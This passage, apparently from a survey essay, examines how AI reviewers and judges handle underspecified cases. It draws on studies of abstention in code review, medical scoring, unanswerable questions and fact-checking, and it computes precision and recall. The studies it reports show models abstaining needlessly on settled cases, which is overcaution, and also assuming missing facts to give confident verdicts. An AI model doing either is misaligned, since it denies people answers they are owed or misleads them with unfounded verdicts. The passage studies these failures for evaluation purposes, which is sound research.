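Most of these comparisons change several things at once. VeriCUA differs from the alternatives in the evidence it receives and the rules it follows, as well as in being allowed to abstain. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026), which has the same problem, tested four kinds of reviewer on shortened records of agents' work and found coverage ranging from 67.3% to 98.7%. The reviewer with the highest coverage was also the most likely to turn a correct negative verdict into a wrong positive one, but abstention may not be the reason, because the reviewers also worked in very different ways.

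In a cleaner part of the VeriCUA study, Sun and colleagues ran the reviewer three times on a set of AndroidWorld runs, chosen largely because they were hard, and combined the results. The reported percentages are consistent with 115 runs, of which the combined reviewer decided 90, wrongly passing two and wrongly failing two. It abstained on the other 25, of which 18 had succeeded. If we counted those abstentions as fails, the wrong passes would stay at two and the wrong fails would rise to 20.

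*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding only a third answer option, though not in code review. Three models answered logic questions whose correct answer was always true or false, then answered the same questions with "Unknown" as an extra choice. On average, the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and the share of questions they answered correctly fell by 19.8 percentage points, from about 79% to 59%.

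Wrong answers became rarer too, falling from about 21 to 6 in every 100 questions, so accuracy on the questions the models did answer rose to about 91%. That figure is misleading on its own, because the new option also removed about four correct answers for every three mistakes it prevented. When the option was removed again, the models got about 66% of the abandoned questions right. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, so the models were responding to the extra choice more than to its meaning.

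In that experiment every abstention was unnecessary. *Resolve, Clear, or Defer* (2026) tested the opposite change in a system that sorts wildlife photographs. After the system had run, the researchers forced a decision on each detection it had deferred and changed nothing else. More detections got a correct automatic label, but on one set of photographs the share of real animals that the system wrongly dismissed as background rose from 2.3% to 7.3%, and the share it mislabeled rose from 3.4% to 6.7%. Forcing a decision made little difference on two sets of aerial images, where the system had deferred almost nothing.

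*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) recorded the verdicts of ten model judges before and after a validation step that could only replace a verdict with an abstention. The step removed a correct verdict more than twice as often as it produced one. In 27 cases, a judge had answered "supported" after marking every passage it assessed as refuting the claim. The validation step rejected these verdicts as inconsistent, but following the judge's own reading of the passages would have given the right answer in 19 of the 27 cases. This problem was not visible in the final accuracy figures, where the judge only appeared to abstain too often.

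None of these experiments used cases where the specification was really open. A team could run such an experiment on its own reviews by having the reviewer record, next to each undetermined verdict, whether it would have passed or failed the work if forced to choose. Once the author has answered, the team can count the mistakes the third verdict prevented and the correct verdicts it delayed. If a reviewer had leaned towards "pass" on all 40 open submissions in the batch of 200, the team would count 15 missed defects prevented and 25 acceptable submissions held up for an answer.

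## How often reviewers abstain correctly

In the batch of 200 submissions, the reviewer with a third verdict recognised all 40 open cases. A real reviewer will miss some of them, and will also send authors questions that the specification already answers. Two rates measure these mistakes:

- **Recall** is the share of open cases on which the reviewer returns "undetermined".
- **Precision** is the share of its undetermined verdicts that fall on open cases.

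Suppose a reviewer returns "undetermined" on 20 of the 40 open cases and on 16 of the 160 settled ones. Its recall is 20/40, or 50%, and its precision is 20/36, or 56%. The authors receive 36 questions, 16 of them unnecessary, and the reviewer guesses on the other 20 open cases.

Precision and recall are each easy to raise alone. A reviewer that always answers "undetermined" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. One that abstains only on the single most obvious gap has a precision of 100% and a recall of 2.5%. VeriCUA's coverage of 70% to 82% measures how often it decided, not whether it was right to abstain on the rest.

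Precision also depends on how common gaps are. If only 10 of the 200 cases were open and the reviewer still flagged half of the open cases and a tenth of the settled ones, it would ask 5 useful questions and 19 needless ones. Its precision would fall to 21%, even though it could still tell open cases from settled ones equally well. A team that improves its specifications can therefore expect a larger share of the remaining questions to be needless.

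### Telling a gap from a contradiction

Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026), in *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, tested whether a model can tell when a specification leaves a point open. The specifications were the written requirements a company needs to replace old mainframe programs. One model call reads the code and writes questions with reference answers, for example about the message a user sees when a zip code doesn't match the state. Another call gets only the question and the specification, answers the question, and reports whether the specification gave enough information. A third call compares the two answers.

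If the answers match, the result is "agree". If they differ, the result is "contradiction" when the answering model reported finding enough information in the text, and "gap" when it reported that the text lacked the information or was too ambiguous. In a review of the code, these three labels would roughly correspond to pass, fail and undetermined.

Matching answers count as agreement even if the model reported that the text was unclear, so a lucky guess hides a gap in the specification. The comparison is also lenient by design, so a specification that only mentions an error message can match code that displays a particular one.

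An expert checked the labels for 120 questions against the source code, once for the original specifications and once for versions that a model had revised. The expert upheld 93 labels (78%) for the originals and 109 (91%) for the revised versions. In 12 of the 27 labels rejected for the originals, the model had found a real mismatch but confused a contradiction with a gap. A reviewer making the same mistake would fail work that it should have left undetermined, or the reverse. If both labels count as "defect", the model was right on 105 of the 120 questions for the originals, so it was better at finding a problem than at telling whether the text was wrong or incomplete.

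The rise from 93 to 109 doesn't show that the model improved at this. After the revisions, 100 of its 120 labels were "agree", which left few chances to confuse the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.65. The expert also worked from an AI's draft judgements and overrode 25 of them for the original specifications and 7 for the revised ones. An expert without the drafts might have rejected more labels.

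The wording of a question can also change the result. Erata and colleagues asked about each of 90 facts from the code twice, once using the code's own identifiers and once in business language. The model reported 61 gaps when the questions used identifiers and 37 when they used business language, although the specifications were the same. The two versions sometimes asked slightly different things, so wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, a reviewer that searches a ticket for the names in the code may well report a gap where the ticket's author stated the rule in other words.

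The only estimate of recall is a rough one, based on an audit of another mainframe system's requirements by professional analysts who had no contact with the researchers. In the part of the audit that the researchers could match to their own results, the analysts had called 28 requirements incomplete, and the model's gap labels pointed to 23 of them (82%). The analysts had called 11 requirements wrong, and contradiction labels pointed to only 4 of them. The 82% probably overstates recall, because the model often saw only excerpts of the documents, and leaving out passages can create gaps. Questions labeled "contradiction" or "gap" also pointed to 45% of the requirements that the analysts had not flagged. The audit wasn't exhaustive, so nobody knows how many of those were false alarms.

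The labels were accurate enough to improve the specifications. A model revised the specifications of 15 programs over seven rounds, using new questions each time. On a fixed set of 911 questions that the model never saw, gaps fell from 256 to 59 and contradictions from 120 to 46. Agreement rose from 59% to 88%, with most of the gain in the first round. A model that revised the same specifications by reading the code, without questions, reached 82% agreement.

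But these repairs depend on the code being right. If a reviewer did the same with an agent's range function, it would find no rule for "5-1", see that the function returns an empty list, and write that into the ticket as the rule. Even with trusted code, 5 of the 30 edits the expert checked introduced a false claim. In a separate run, the specification had a correct rule that sent users from an administration menu to the sign-on screen, and the revision replaced it with an incorrect reference answer.

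### Judging too early and abstaining too often

A reviewer can fail at a gap by deciding when it should abstain, or by abstaining when the answer is settled. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, measured both errors with medical scoring systems. Such a system gives points for findings like age or high blood pressure, and a patient meets a criterion if the total reaches a threshold T. When some findings are missing, the total can lie anywhere between a minimum S_min and a maximum S_max. The correct answer is then:

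- "met" if S_min ≥ T;
- "not met" if S_max < T;
- "unable to determine" if S_min < T ≤ S_max.

This is the rule for admissible readings in another form.

GPT-5.2 abstained needlessly in one case involving the Apgar score for newborns. The description gave four of the five findings, worth 7 points in total, and left out muscle tone, which is worth 0 to 2. A score of 7 or more is normal, so the baby met the criterion whatever its muscle tone. The model scored the four findings correctly, as 2, 2, 2 and 1, but answered "unable to determine" because one item was missing.

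Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake in a case of pancreatitis. The patient had no points so far, but four laboratory values were missing, and the case would have been severe if three of them were abnormal. The model worked this out but still answered "not met", on the grounds that the known results were normal.

Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. They tested each model only on scoring systems it had explained correctly, so the errors can't be due to not knowing the rules. When the description was complete, the models were right at least 93% of the time. The table combines the results for all eight models, using counts reconstructed from the published rates. Settled cases include those with complete information.

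| Prompt | Open cases marked "unable to determine" | Errors on settled cases | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 100 of 226 | 29 of 440 | 44% | at least 78% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 124 of 226 | 23 of 440 | 55% | at least 84% |
| Reasoning and a warning against mistakes | 144 of 226 | 32 of 440 | 64% | at least 82% |

The precision figures are minimums because some errors on settled cases were wrong verdicts instead of needless abstentions. They would be lower if fewer than a third of the cases were open, as in the 200-submission batch.

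Low recall was the larger problem. With step-by-step reasoning, the models made 125 errors. In 102, they assumed a plausible value for something missing. In another 18, they treated the gap itself as decisive, and either abstained or chose the more severe answer as a precaution. The tester that required "1h 0m 0s" made the first kind of mistake by supplying a rule that the ticket lacked.

The warning tells the model that the person asking will go to prison if it makes mistakes, and that it should abstain when unsure. This raised Llama 4 Maverick's recall from 73% to 86% but lowered its accuracy on incomplete but settled cases from 81% to 62%. Across all models and prompts, those that did better on open cases tended to do worse on these settled ones. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the models mostly adjust how often they abstain, without getting better at recognising when they should,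 and that reducing one error inevitably increases the other.

The results don't support a fixed trade-off between recall and accuracy on settled cases. The same warning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall from 50% to 67% without any new errors on settled cases, and GPT-4o improved on both kinds of case. These differences are uncertain because there were only about 30 cases of each kind per model.

Asking a model to check its own answers did little to catch verdicts given too early. When o3-pro reviewed its 32 step-by-step answers on open cases in a separate session, it approved 28, of which only 8 were right.

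### Recognising a gap and deciding anyway

In the pancreatitis answer, Gemini 3 Pro listed the missing values and still gave a verdict. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often models do this. They gave two open models questions that lacked necessary information, mostly in mathematics, science, history and medicine. Another model checked whether the reasoning identified the missing information, and the researchers compared this with the final answer.

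DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B identified the problem in 45.3% of cases but abstained in only 18.6%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking identified it in 52.9% and abstained in 21.1%. In more than half of the cases where they had written down what was missing, both models made an assumption and answered anyway.

Gu and colleagues tried to close this gap by training the models to first classify each question as answerable or unanswerable, and to abstain if they classify it as unanswerable. They also tried simply instructing the models to check for missing information before answering. The last column of the table shows the measured rates applied to the batch with 40 open and 160 settled cases.

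| Model and method | Gap identified | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Precision in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, unchanged | 45.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek, instruction | 56.5% | 52.7% | 0.4% | 97% |
| DeepSeek, trained | 88.7% | 88.5% | 7.6% | 74% |
| Qwen, unchanged | 52.9% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Qwen, instruction | 72.8% | 65.8% | 1.2% | 93% |
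| Qwen, trained | 72.9% | 72.4% | 5.3% | 77% |

After training, the models almost always abstained once they had identified a gap, but the instruction achieved most of that improvement with little downside. For Qwen, using training instead of the instruction would catch about 3 more open cases in the batch and add about 7 needless questions. For DeepSeek, it would catch about 14 more and add about 12. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a needless question is compared with a wrong verdict.

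Needless abstentions are hard to eliminate through training. During training, a model lost a point for abstaining on an answerable question but scored zero for a wrong answer. The trained models still declined 5% to 8% of the questions they could have answered.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had already found the same pattern on a larger scale in *AbstentionBench*. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight, which is not stated. Precision was generally high, so they concentrated on recall. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on questions that nobody can answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details.

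Further training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. In two pairs of models, the version trained to reason abstained 24% less on average than the original, and it often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in its reasoning. Allowing more reasoning generally reduced abstention further, though it raised accuracy on questions that had answers. Kirichenko and colleagues used a small model to decide which responses counted as abstentions. It was right on 88% of a hand-checked sample, so small differences between the tested models mean little.

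The models in both studies are small or old by current standards, so the exact rates probably don't describe today's reviewers. The distinction between identifying a gap and acting on it is still useful. A team can check a reviewer's written reasoning for unclear requirements that are not reflected in the verdict. If there are many, telling the reviewer to first decide whether the requirements are clear enough to judge the work may help more than using a stronger model.

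### Fact-checkers and "not enough information"

Fact-checking has long allowed verdicts other than true or false. In the AVeriTeC dataset, professional fact-checks are labelled "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". These labels make it possible to calculate precision and recall for a model's abstentions.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (November 2026) gave four models the same evidence for 300 claims, 45 of which were labelled "not enough information". The rates in the table are calculated from the published counts.

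| Judge | "Not enough information" verdicts | Correct | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 93 | 33 | 73% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 151 | 38 | 84% | 25% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 139 | 36 | 80% | 26% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30 billion | 218 | 42 | 93% | 19% |

All three larger models abstained more often than the smallest one, and most of their extra abstentions were needless. Nemotron's precision was barely above the 15% it would have reached by abstaining at random. The scoring is somewhat harsh, because it also counts an abstention as wrong when the reference label was "conflicting evidence". In a specification, a conflict between two passages can be a good reason to answer "undetermined".

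Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Kirichenko and colleagues found that size had almost no effect on abstention in Llama models between 8 and 405 billion parameters. In the fact-checking study, the researchers used the 9-billion model to develop a prompt that required evidence for the whole claim. The larger models applied this requirement literally. One claim named two men who were jailed for eight months after throwing bacon at a mosque, but the evidence described the attack and the sentences without naming the men. The small judge accepted the claim, while the 27-billion judge and Gemma answered "not enough information". SAURON's objection to a billing date without a year was similar, and in both cases it's debatable whether the literal reading was a mistake.

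The researchers also removed all the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The smallest judge still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27-billion-parameter judge on 21. Most of those verdicts matched the reference label, perhaps because the models remembered the facts or because some of the remaining passages did bear on the claim. The larger judge decided less often both with the evidence and without it, so it was more reluctant in general, not necessarily better at recognising when evidence is missing.

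An abstention may also come from a validation step rather than from the judge model. In the main test in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, which used 293 claims, the system abstained on 34 claims whose reference label was "supported" or "refuted". The judge had the complete reference evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of these and gave a definite verdict on the other 18, but the validation step overrode those verdicts.

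One rule caused 8 of the 18 overrides. When a claim contains a word such as "said" or "declared", the rule triggers a second model call to check who made the statement. The rule applied to a claim that a first coronavirus case "had been declared" in a county by a certain date, although the claim was about the case, not anyone's words. It also applied to a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states", because "states" can be a verb.

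The judge's own 15 abstentions mostly involved an inference that it declined to make. For example, it had a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction and would not conclude that the film isn't horror. The annotators had drawn that conclusion. (A film can be both, so the judge had a point.)

When ten judges read identical evidence, each abstained on between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims with a definite label. Rules caused only 85 of the 476 abstentions, partly because the rule about reported statements wasn't yet in use. Many abstentions fell on the same claims. On 76 claims no judge abstained, and on 26 at least seven did. Those claims could be hard, their evidence could have been incomplete, or the models could share a weakness. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

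Overrides could cause the same problem for a code reviewer. Suppose a program accepts a fail only if the reviewer quotes the clause that the work violates, and changes the verdict to "undetermined" if the quotation doesn't match the specification. A typing error in the quotation would then look like a gap in the specification. It is safer to make the model judge again, as the triage in TestSuiteBench does, and to store its original verdict next to the final one.

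### What carries over to specifications

These tasks all differ somewhat from reviewing work against an incomplete specification. In fact-checking, for example, "not enough information" means that evidence is missing, and a search may find it, but a missing rule has to come from the specification's author.

The medical task is easier than reviewing a ticket in one important respect. A scoring system lists every item and the points it can add, so a model can calculate the range of possible scores, but a ticket doesn't list its admissible readings. The gaps in the unanswerable mathematics questions are also unusually clear-cut, because researchers often made them by deleting a necessary fact from a complete problem. The range ticket, by contrast, looks complete until someone thinks of a reversed range. A reviewer also sees finished work that has already filled the gap in one plausible way,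 which may make the gap harder to notice.

Questions about a mainframe specification come closest, but each question already names a behaviour, and the model only has to find out whether the text covers it. A reviewer has to think of the question first. For these reasons, recall on real specifications could well be lower than in these studies. Precision is harder to predict because it depends on how many gaps the specifications have and how strictly the reviewer reads.

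### Who decides what a text leaves open

Measuring precision and recall requires a list of the cases that are really open, and people don't agree on that list. In a later part of the mainframe study, five specialists reviewed 24 reported defects, most of them missing behaviour. A majority called 15 genuine and 7 false, and two were tied. The specialists were unanimous on only six of the 18 defects that all five felt able to judge. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the same measure for several raters, was 0.13. When "unable to determine" counted as an answer, kappa over all 24 defects was 0.04, hardly better than chance.

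The amount of disagreement depended on the type of defect. Seven defects concerned the content of records and rules for handling data, and 34 of the 35 votes on them were "genuine". Another ten concerned navigation and screens, and the votes on those split 24 to 24 with two abstentions. The specialists disagreed about which parts of the old interface the new system had to preserve. Similarly, two people can agree that a ticket has no rule for "5-1" but disagree about whether it needs one.

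Erata and colleagues applied their method to the official command documentation of Redis, a widely used database, and recorded 242 gaps in 600 questions. Some of these were details that the documentation was never meant to cover. Models also differ in which missing details they count as gaps. In the audit, GPT-5.6 rejected about twice as many specifications as either of the other reviewers.

Human labels hide much of this if raters must pick a single verdict. Guerdan and colleagues describe an alternative called response sets, in which a rater marks every answer that seems reasonable. For a review, the response set could be pass only, fail only, or both.

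Suppose 30% of raters think that a submission can only pass, 10% think it can only fail, and 60% think that the text allows either verdict. Suppose also that, when they must choose, four in five of the undecided raters choose "pass". The share of pass labels is then

0.30 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.78.

Because 78% of the votes are for "pass", the case looks like a fairly clear pass, and a reviewer that returned "undetermined" would be marked wrong, even though most of the raters agree that the case is undetermined. An even split is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from raters who all find both verdicts reasonable or from two groups that are each certain of their own reading.

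This effect distorted the choice of judge in the toxicity experiment. Response sets avoid it, but someone still has to decide what share of raters must mark both verdicts before a case counts as open. The submission above is open at a threshold of one half but settled at two thirds. The same reviewer's precision and recall will change with the threshold, so a report should state it.

None of the studies here compares undetermined verdicts on agents' code with the decisions of the specifications' authors. A team could make that comparison on its own reviews by asking each author what the work should do and whether the specification already settled it. The second question is needed because an author can have a firm view on "5-1" without having written it down. Authors are also likely to find their own text clearer than others do, so the team should ask a few independent readers to mark every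 verdict that the text allows.

Measuring recall takes more work than measuring precision. The undetermined verdicts come with questions, and the replies show how many were needed, but the missed gaps are hidden among the passes and fails. In the batch with 50% recall, 20 of the 164 definite verdicts fall on open cases. If the team checks 50 of the 164 at random, it will find about six. The 95% interval for the number missed is then roughly 9 to 39, which puts recall between about a third and two thirds. A useful estimate requires checking a few hundred passes and fails, including many that nobody had questioned.
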